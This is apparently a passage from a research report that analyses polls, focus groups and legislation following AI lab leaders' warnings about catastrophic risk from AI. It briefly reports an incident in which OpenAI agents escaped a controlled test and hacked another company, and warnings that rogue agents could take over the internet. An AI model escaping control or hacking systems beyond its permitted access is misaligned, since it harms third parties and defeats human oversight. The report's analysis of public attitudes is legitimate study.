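| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

No theme on this list concerns the people who signed the statement. The researchers recorded even a theme that only two people mentioned (that AI has no physical body), so if the public had mainly seen the statement as a bid for favourable regulation or as an advertisement, some of that ought to have appeared in what people wrote. Instead, people argued with the statement's claim. One remembered writing a school paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that everyone was still here 39 years later. Another wrote that they couldn't get Siri to take down a text message.

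This doesn't show that people trusted the signatories. Respondents were reacting to one sentence, and many may not have known that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. Verasight asked about suspicion of the companies three years later, by which time it may have grown. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and Rethink Priorities itself warns that their explanations may be rationalisations.

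The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war annoyed some people. Some objected that AI was nowhere near as bad as nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43 percent of younger people said other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people. Mentioning nuclear war may therefore have persuaded some readers and put others off. Rethink Priorities points out that a person could reject the comparison and still favour action on AI.

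People can also agree with the statement without demanding a law. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to get attention for AI risk, but see little strong evidence that it and similar warnings increased public interest in regulation.

### Lab leaders in a focus group

The focus groups that Engagious held in the summer of 2026 came closest to testing lab leaders as messengers. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, one in July and one in August. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial or move an on-screen slider up when they like or believe what they hear, and down when they don't. Software averages the positions second by second, so researchers can see at which sentence the average fell. A moderator then asks people why they reacted as they did.

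The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, details emerged of the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped and hacked others. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the script with the incident. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident before.

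Bayes' rule would predict this for a suspicious audience. Someone who thinks Altman would say anything to get attention can ignore his opinion, but it's harder to explain why OpenAI would want its own model to hack somebody. People also find stories more gripping than a list of names.

Still, two rounds of focus groups with different scripts are weak evidence. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the incident, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, which set people talking about *The Terminator* and *2001*. Either change could have helped. In a small group, two or three people can also shift the average a lot, and one confident speaker can sway the others. Engagious gives no dial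 scores or group sizes, so readers have only its own judgement of how strong the effect was.

The July result can't show which of the three names put conservatives off, either. Some may have liked Musk but disliked Altman, or been unmoved by advice from any technology executive. A proper test would randomly split perhaps 3,000 conservatives into three equal groups. One group would get the passage about the executives, one the passage about the incident and one neither, with the rest of the script unchanged.

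In July, people supported the six policies in the script, including federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This makes the choice of messenger look less important, since conservatives who didn't believe Altman could still want his company regulated. They were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted the bureaucracy that would carry it out.

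### Experiments that change the speaker

No published experiment appears to have tested whether Americans or Britons judge the same warning about extinction from AI differently when told it came from a lab leader rather than an independent scientist, though such an experiment would not be difficult to run.

The closest experiment is Zhang (2026), which randomly showed 635 Chinese adults one of 12 mock posts about a risk from AI on the social network Weibo in April 2026. Each post described a visible or invisible risk and was attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, then rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI. The dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the experiment but includes no analysis of the results. With only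 about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect a large difference between companies and scientists but would easily miss a small one. The results also might not hold elsewhere, because trust in companies and government is different in China.

Other experiments have varied the speaker but not whether the speaker has a stake. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the source was a scientist or a news article, but neither was selling AI. Verasight's June 2026 survey asked about a proposal that AI companies hand over half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 percent without his name and 64 percent with it, a gap barely small enough to be due to chance given the sample size. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with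 it.

The Sanders result shows that people respond to a speaker's politics as well as his motives. Musk had worked in the Trump administration and then quarrelled with the president, and Anthropic was in open dispute with the government by mid-2026. A Republican who rejected a warning from Amodei that summer might have suspected regulatory capture or simply sided with the president.

To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference between a lab leader and a scientist, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group. It would also help to vary the stake while keeping the speaker the same. Everyone could read the same warning from Amodei, but some would be told that the law he wants would cost Anthropic a lot, and others that it would mostly hurt smaller rivals. If the old experiments on statements against interest apply to AI, the first group should believe him more.

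### Whether company pledges weaken support for laws

Companies that ask for regulation often promise to behave well in the meantime, which could reassure people enough that they stop wanting a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on environmental rules with ordinary voters, environmental activists and government officials.

Participants first said how strongly they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary promise by companies and answered again. The promise was either demanding (containers with 70 percent recycled content) or modest (30 percent), and either all the companies in the industry or only half of them had joined. Even fairly modest promises reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the drop was largest when every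 company took part.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on the answers. Supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases when companies made no promise, 16 percent when the whole industry made a modest promise, and 4 percent when the whole industry made a demanding one. The modest promise served the companies nearly as well as the demanding one and would presumably cost them far less. People cared more about how many companies had joined than about what they had promised to do.

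Participants in such a study answer the same question before and after the promise, only minutes apart, and some may change their answer because they can tell the researchers expect the promise to matter. That can't easily explain why participants responded so much more to the number of companies than to the recycled content.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports the opposite effect. Its two studies looked at companies that had adopted practices some people wanted to make compulsory, such as sustainable forestry or selling only cage-free eggs. News that a company had adopted such a practice could increase support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics.

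The two findings may be compatible. A promise to use some recycled plastic offers people a milder alternative to a ban on plastic packaging. A law on cage-free eggs would make everyone do what the company already does, and the company's example suggests that the law is practical and the problem is real. By this reasoning, a joint promise by all the leading AI companies to test their models would weaken support for a licensing agency. If one company instead published its test results and called for a law to make its rivals do the same, support for that law would grow. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

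In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, a large majority of American voters preferred required government review to voluntary review, which suggests that company promises wouldn't easily satisfy them. But the question put the two options side by side, reminding people that a law was possible. People usually hear about a safety pledge without that reminder. Malhotra and colleagues' participants also supported strict rules when first asked, but their support dropped after they learned that the companies were already doing something about the problem.

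## Opinion before and after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

A survey experiment measures how one text affects readers within minutes. The lab leaders' warnings reached the public through weeks of news, and no comparison group went without them, so researchers have to estimate their effect by comparing polls from before and after. They can do this for the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in the spring of 2023, and for the September 2026 warning, when the head of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down.

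### The rise of 2023

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent by August 2023. It has stayed about the same since, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

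Almost all of the change happened in less than eight months, a period that included both the main warnings of 2023 and the spread of ChatGPT. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey began, so most respondents had probably never used it. GPT-4 and the pause letter came in March, followed by Altman's testimony and the extinction statement in May.

Two polls aren't enough to determine how much each of these events contributed to the 14-point rise, from 38 to 52 percent. Chatbots might account for 12 points and the warnings for 2, or the other way round. Pew could have narrowed this down by asking its question just before the extinction statement and again two weeks later, when the chatbots would have changed little.

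Even then, it might not make sense to assign each cause a separate share of the change in opinion. The pause letter was a reaction to GPT-4, and journalists had more reason to report a warning about AI when their readers had just started using it. If Altman had given the same warning in 2019, it might have alarmed almost nobody.

Overall concern stayed level after 2023, even though lab leaders kept issuing warnings and many more people started using chatbots. That fits the pattern at the Harvard event, where people new to the arguments changed their estimates most, but the fading novelty of ChatGPT could also explain it. Although the overall level held steady, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that young adults' concern kept climbing, and so did worry about job losses.

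### The appeal of 12 September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without either company knowing at first (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In early September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

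Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, not to stop. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan with three parts:

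- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops, and Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others;
- the leading companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies;
- these countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, beginning with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

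Amodei thought it would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, and harder still to get them to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Anthropic's head of public policy also asked for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

The appeal asked for far more than the extinction statement had. Altman quickly agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk, who had a stake because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, wrote that "Dario is right", and other industry leaders made similar statements over the next few days. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made the usual accusation, saying Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

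President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Democrats used his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the campaign for November's midterms.

The difference between polls from August and late September reflects the combined effect of a resignation, an appeal, a presidential rejection and an election campaign. News of the hacking was also still spreading during that period. In Engagious's focus groups, the hacking alone seemed to persuade people more than warnings from executives had.

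Researchers can sometimes do better if a survey is already under way when news breaks. They could compare people who answered on Friday 11 September with people who answered on Sunday, since both groups could already have heard about the resignation. The groups might still differ, because people who answer promptly tend to be easier to reach. No pollster appears to have published such a comparison for that weekend.

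### Comparing the same question

In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. YouGov found the same percentage in early October, three weeks after the appeal, but the two polls differed in ways that could hide a change in opinion.

The three answers in May (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. In October, 7 percent said they didn't know. In a July YouGov poll, which is a closer match to October's, 63 percent said "too quickly" and about 11 percent chose none of the three answers.

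Leaving out people without an opinion makes the polls easier to compare. Among those with an opinion, 71 percent (63 of every 89) said in July that AI was advancing too quickly, the same as in May. The apparent drop between May and July may therefore have come entirely from letting people say they were unsure. In October, the share was 76 percent (71 of every 93).

The same calculation works for other polls from 2026. Hendrix lists one by Fox News, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives another. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a third by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

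| Month in 2026 | Pollster | People asked | Too fast | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | Registered voters | 59% | 1% | 60% |
| February | Pew Research Center | Adults | 63% | 16% | 75% |
| May | YouGov | Adults | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| July | YouGov | Adults | 63% | 11% | 71% |
| Late September | AP-NORC | Adults | 64% | 1% | 65% |
| Early October | YouGov | Registered voters | 71% | 7% | 76% |

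The last two rows show polls taken after the appeal, and their results don't stand out from the others. Only YouGov asked both before and after it, and its figures suggest a rise of about five points since July. Some of that rise may come from the change in who answered. Registered voters are older on average than all adults, and the AI Policy Institute's June poll found older voters much more concerned about AI than younger ones. Leaving out undecided respondents also assumes they would have split the same way as everyone else, which may not be true.

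The party figures changed more than the total. Between July and October, the share saying AI was advancing too quickly rose from 68 to 82 percent among Democrats and from 65 to 74 percent among independents, but only from 56 to 59 percent among Republicans, a change that could easily be due to chance. Republicans who heard Amodei's appeal that week probably also heard the president dismiss it, while Democrats heard their own candidates take up the issue.

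The partisan split had begun earlier, though. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By May 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that AI was moving too fast (77 versus 68 percent). The questions differ, but Democrats seem to have lost their relative optimism before the appeal. In the week after it, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

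### How much change chance can produce

Quinnipiac University asked adults the same question in March and in late September, which allows a cleaner comparison. In March, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 percent did. These results show no sign that the appeal made people like AI less.

A drop of two points could easily be luck. Statisticians judge this by working out the standard error of the change, which is the typical size of a difference that two random samples would show if nobody's opinion had moved. The formula is

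standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people asked. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March and 1,202 in September, so

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,397 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,202) = √(0.000177 + 0.000207) = 0.0196

or about 2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual margin, 3.8 points. The true change is therefore plausibly anywhere between a fall of 5.8 points and a rise of 1.8.

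That margin is a little too small, because the formula assumes a perfectly random sample. Pollsters give extra weight to answers from groups they found hard to reach, which makes the results less stable. Quinnipiac's published margins of 3.3 and 3.5 points account for this. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined margin of 4.8 points, so the plausible range runs from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 2.8.

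This is more useful than saying that the change was not significant, because it makes a jump of five or ten points after the appeal very unlikely, at least on this question. By contrast, the share expecting more harm than good had risen from 44 to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, an increase of more than twice the margin.

Reuters and Ipsos had an even closer baseline. Lange reports that in their poll of 17 to 20 September, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. The September sample was 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change is 3.8 points, so chance could explain the 3-point rise. A record high is also not very remarkable after only a few months of polling.

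These national averages could hide an effect on the people who heard the appeal. In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If that news had made negative views 5 points more common among them and changed nobody else's mind, the national figure would have risen by about 3.5 points. In a poll of this size, a rise that small usually can't be distinguished from chance.

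### Higher on the list of priorities

The most noticeable change is in how many people want politicians to deal with AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. According to its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 percent chose AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. With samples of 1,000, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points between August and October, and the share rose by 10.

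AI gained more than any other issue on the list in 2026. That put it level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose. People picked from a list that included AI, so these figures don't measure salience in the strict sense. Gallup asks an open question instead, and technology barely registered in the July answers. An October reading would be a better test of whether people had begun to think of AI unprompted.

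Navigator Research also found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025. The increase is probably not just chance, but the hacking, the fight over data centres and much else besides the appeal happened in the ten months between the polls. Support may have risen gradually all year. Navigator's priority figures are more informative because they cover August, September and October.

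News coverage often affects which issues people consider important more than it affects their opinions on those issues. That could explain why AI rose so quickly on the list of priorities while Quinnipiac's figure for harm stayed level. Most Americans already had doubts about AI, and the events of September may have persuaded some of them that the government should deal with it soon. The election campaign could have had the same effect.

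British opinion offers a partial check because American party politics affects it less. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry after the same week of warnings. But Britons could read about the hacking and the resignation as easily as about Amodei's essay, so a rise in worry there can't be attributed to the appeal alone either.

All of these polls took place within about three weeks of the appeal, so they can't show whether AI kept its place among people's priorities once the election was over and other news had replaced it.

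### Between 48 and 77 percent for slowing down

Four polls on what should happen to the pace of AI development, conducted between 13 and 27 September, gave very different impressions of how many people agreed with Amodei.

| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Slow down, pause or stop | Keep going or object to slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 48% for a pause | 31% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 44% |
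| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 | 55% call slowing down good | 13% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 | 30% stop, 47% slow down | 19% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac questions are the most alike. Both offered four choices, from stopping to speeding up, yet 55 percent chose stopping or slowing down in one poll and 77 percent did in the other. The 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Opinion is also unlikely to have changed that much in a week, since Quinnipiac's figure for harm had barely moved in six months.

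The wording is a more likely explanation. CBS asked whether companies should "slow down development" or "stop development", without giving a reason. Quinnipiac asked whether they should slow down or stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Those words give a reason for the delay and imply that it will end. They also make keeping the current pace sound like a decision to skip the safety check. Only 14 percent chose the current pace, compared with 37 percent in the CBS poll. The effect was strongest for stopping altogether, which was two and a half times as popular in Quinnipiac's poll. CBS also used an online panel, while Quinnipiac normally interviews people by telephone, and some people may answer more cautiously to a live interviewer.

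The Reuters and CBS polls both found 55 percent in favor of a slowdown. Only 13 percent were against it in the Reuters poll, because about a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while nearly everyone in the CBS poll picked a speed. A journalist could accurately report from the Reuters poll that supporters of a slowdown outnumber opponents by four to one, or from the CBS poll that the country is fairly evenly divided.

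People answering Politico's question could say either that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, or that development of more advanced AI should continue for its benefits. They could not choose slower progress, which is what Amodei proposed. The 48 percent who chose a pause may therefore be more or less than the share who support his plan.

The four questions show that a slowdown was popular, but not that Amodei made it popular, because none of them appears to have an identical version from before his appeal. Treating the CBS and Quinnipiac polls as a trend would suggest a surge that probably never happened. Amodei was asking for something that most people already wanted. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. After the appeal, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have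 to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, but the wording differs too much to call this a six-point increase.

### Believing the leaders without trusting them

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, which began the day after the appeal, asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of Americans thought the leaders genuinely believe it. Twenty-six percent thought they were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

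Landymore took this to mean that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll found wide agreement with the warnings. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. But people could have reached those views before the leaders spoke. In Jain's June poll, 27 percent of voters already called extinction from AI likely.

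People can also think a leader is sincere without trusting him. Ten days after Politico's poll, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Another 3 percent trusted them a lot. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders but think they believe their own warnings.

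That combination is not contradictory. These people do not suspect what Eagly and colleagues called a reporting bias, but they may still think the leaders have poor judgement. Or they may think that somebody who believes a product could kill everyone and keeps building it does not deserve trust. The researcher who left Anthropic made roughly that argument.

The marketing option also covers only one kind of suspicion. Palihapitiya complained that Amodei wanted power, not publicity, and a person who agreed with him might have struggled to answer Politico's question. Suspicion about power was very common before the appeal. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI, and 78 percent said that one aim was to gain more power. But 71 percent said that one aim was to make scientific and medical advances. When a survey lets people name several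 motives, many name both good and bad ones.

There is little sign that the appeal won the leaders much trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in them, about the same as the share of young adults who trusted Amodei in the August CNBC poll and lower than the share who trusted Altman. The comparison is loose because the polls asked different questions of different age groups. Nor did the appeal convince most people that the companies had the danger under control. In the Reuters poll a week later, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

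Amodei's appeal also stressed the danger of agents escaping human control, which is not most people's main fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. The poll followed months of news about agents that had escaped human control.

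### Whether the warnings made AI unpopular

Critics such as David Sacks, who accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear, imply that the industry's own warnings have made the public distrust AI. If so, opinion of AI should get worse after prominent warnings and not much worse without them.

AI had become less popular before the September appeal, so the appeal was not the original cause. In a survey published in the summer of 2026, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac's eleven-point rise was complete by March. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

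The effect of the 2023 warnings is harder to judge. Pew's figure rose sharply that year and never came back down, as one would expect if the warnings had done lasting damage. But Gallup's figure for harm fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, when Semafor says attitudes were improving. These results are compatible, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may decide that AI does about as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited about where it is going. On Gallup's measure, though, any damage from the 2023 warnings had largely faded by 2025.

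Opinion worsened again between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Amodei made his prediction about entry-level jobs in May 2025 and published another alarming essay in January 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of workers worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. Amodei's warnings may have contributed to that, along with layoffs and people's own experience of what the tools can do.

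The share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent in the same eleven months, almost as much as the figure for daily life. The lab leaders' best-known warnings were about extinction and jobs, not schools, and parents and teachers had presumably seen students use chatbots to do their homework, so people's own experience seems to be part of the explanation. This isn't certain, because Brodeur and colleagues found that bad news about AI's electricity use also lowered people's opinion of its effect on humanity, and worries about jobs could have spread to schools in the same way.

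Differences between countries also count against the simplest version of the claim. The lab leaders addressed the whole world, yet South Koreans remained far less worried about AI than Americans. American news media may have covered the warnings more, but something besides the warnings must help explain such a large gap.

Public anger about AI may also lead executives to issue warnings. Berkowitz noted that there was already a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" about AI when Amodei published his essay. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to care about their reputations. Amodei may have written the essay entirely because of the danger he described. But if executives are more willing to call for restraint when the public is already angry, warnings and unpopularity will tend to appear together even if the warnings don't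 change anyone's mind.

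## How lawmakers and officials have responded

Warnings from lab leaders could lead to new rules without changing public opinion, because lawmakers hear them too. By December 2026, the European Union, China and California had binding rules for the makers of advanced AI. The US federal government relied mainly on voluntary promises, even though lab leaders had made their best-known requests for regulation in Washington.

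### Which rules are in force

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT nor the warnings of 2023 can explain why Europe decided to regulate, though they may have affected what the law covers. The original text contained almost nothing about general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and negotiators wrote most of the rules for them in 2022 and 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups. The final law kept binding duties, including risk assessments for the most capable models. It entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

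China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Many companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, which is fairly close to the licence Altman had asked the US Senate for. But the rules also require the output to reflect "core socialist values". The Chinese government already censored the internet, so it had reasons to act quickly that were unrelated to the risk of human extinction.

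The number of AI bills introduced in the United States overstates how much lawmakers did. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law. Many of those dealt with a single use of AI, such as policing or faked political advertisements.

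California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The bill drew on a report by experts whom the governor had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the month it passed, so the company may have helped it pass but did not initiate it.

Federal policy has reversed more than once. President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026, he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced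 models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) called the change drastic. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the order is voluntary and that officials can't use it to block a release.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China's rules for generative AI | In force |
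| October 2023 | Biden's order on reporting safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | In force, with duties arriving in stages |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| May 2025 | Federal law against sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | In force |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on review before release | Voluntary |
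| June 2026 | House draft on audits and state laws | Proposal |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary |

The House draft, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

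Governments regulated chatbots much sooner after their release than they did social media. They acted even earlier on nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified food, setting binding rules before either went on sale. The rules for AI are weaker than those for reactors, since an American company can release a new model without federal permission.

### What became of Altman's licence

In May 2023, twelve days before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to discuss AI. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in October Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which resembles Altman's idea of a threshold, but it did not require licences.

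The hearing's influence was clearer in the Senate. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that questioned Altman, published an outline for a law, which Congress never passed. The outline included an independent body that would license the most advanced models, much as Altman had suggested.

By May 2025 Altman had turned against government approval before release, but the two senators still supported it. That September, they introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them.

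Altman's testimony probably helped put licensing on the agenda, since senators could quote the head of the leading company in support of it. It did not lead to a licensing requirement, and we can't tell whether it hastened Biden's order. The companies' promises of July 2023 may have mattered more, because a president can more easily require reports on tests that companies have already agreed to run.

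### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and put the same questions to a new sample in May and June 2023. The first survey had 524 complete responses and the second had 504.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials who wanted government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
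| Democrats who did | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who did | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, and chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 6 between samples of this size. A change in the sample's party makeup can't explain the rise either, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

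The timing makes it hard to say what changed officials' minds. Altman testified and the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement while the second survey was under way, but ChatGPT had been available for half a year by then. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether the officials who had followed the warnings were the ones who changed their minds.

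The officials' expectations had little in common with the lab leaders' warnings. In Hatz and colleagues' combined data from both surveys, 83 percent of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. Forty-eight percent expected job losses in their own communities, while 17 percent expected gains. The most popular policies were stricter data privacy rules (80 percent) and retraining for workers (76 percent), and 72 percent also wanted regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about policies than about AI's effects.

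More than half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any within a few years. But by 2026, many towns were in disputes over data centres.

### Emails to state legislators

Researchers can observe what officials do as well as survey them about what they want. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, in an experiment described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They sent each office one of six messages at random, each inviting it to an online seminar. Some messages told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. The messages also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was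 about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the seminar that December. Stories increased engagement by 34 percent compared with the basic email, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. Their later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives 30 percent for stories. They concluded that the two approaches worked about equally well. The ethical messages did as well as the economic ones.

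These increases are relative, so they may describe small numbers of people. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, a 34 percent increase would mean 67 responded to an email with a story. The basic email also gave people less to click on, since it had the seminar invitation and a link to the think tank's website but no story or fact sheet.

The experiment used clicks to measure whether an email about AI could get attention in a busy office, which is a necessary first step, but it did not measure support for regulation. The person who clicks may be an assistant, and a legislator who opposes AI rules might open a fact sheet to prepare an argument. Even a legislator whom the story persuades still has to deal with party leaders, lobbyists and other bills.

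The results suggest that a vivid case of harm can interest a legislator as much as expert facts can. They don't show that Altman or Amodei would get the same response, because the study took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and its messages neither came from anyone like a lab leader nor warned of catastrophe.

Campaigners have since got some politicians to make public commitments, which are closer to votes. In December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a call by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But parliamentarians were not approached at random, and those who signed may already have been sympathetic.

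### The White House's answer in September 2026

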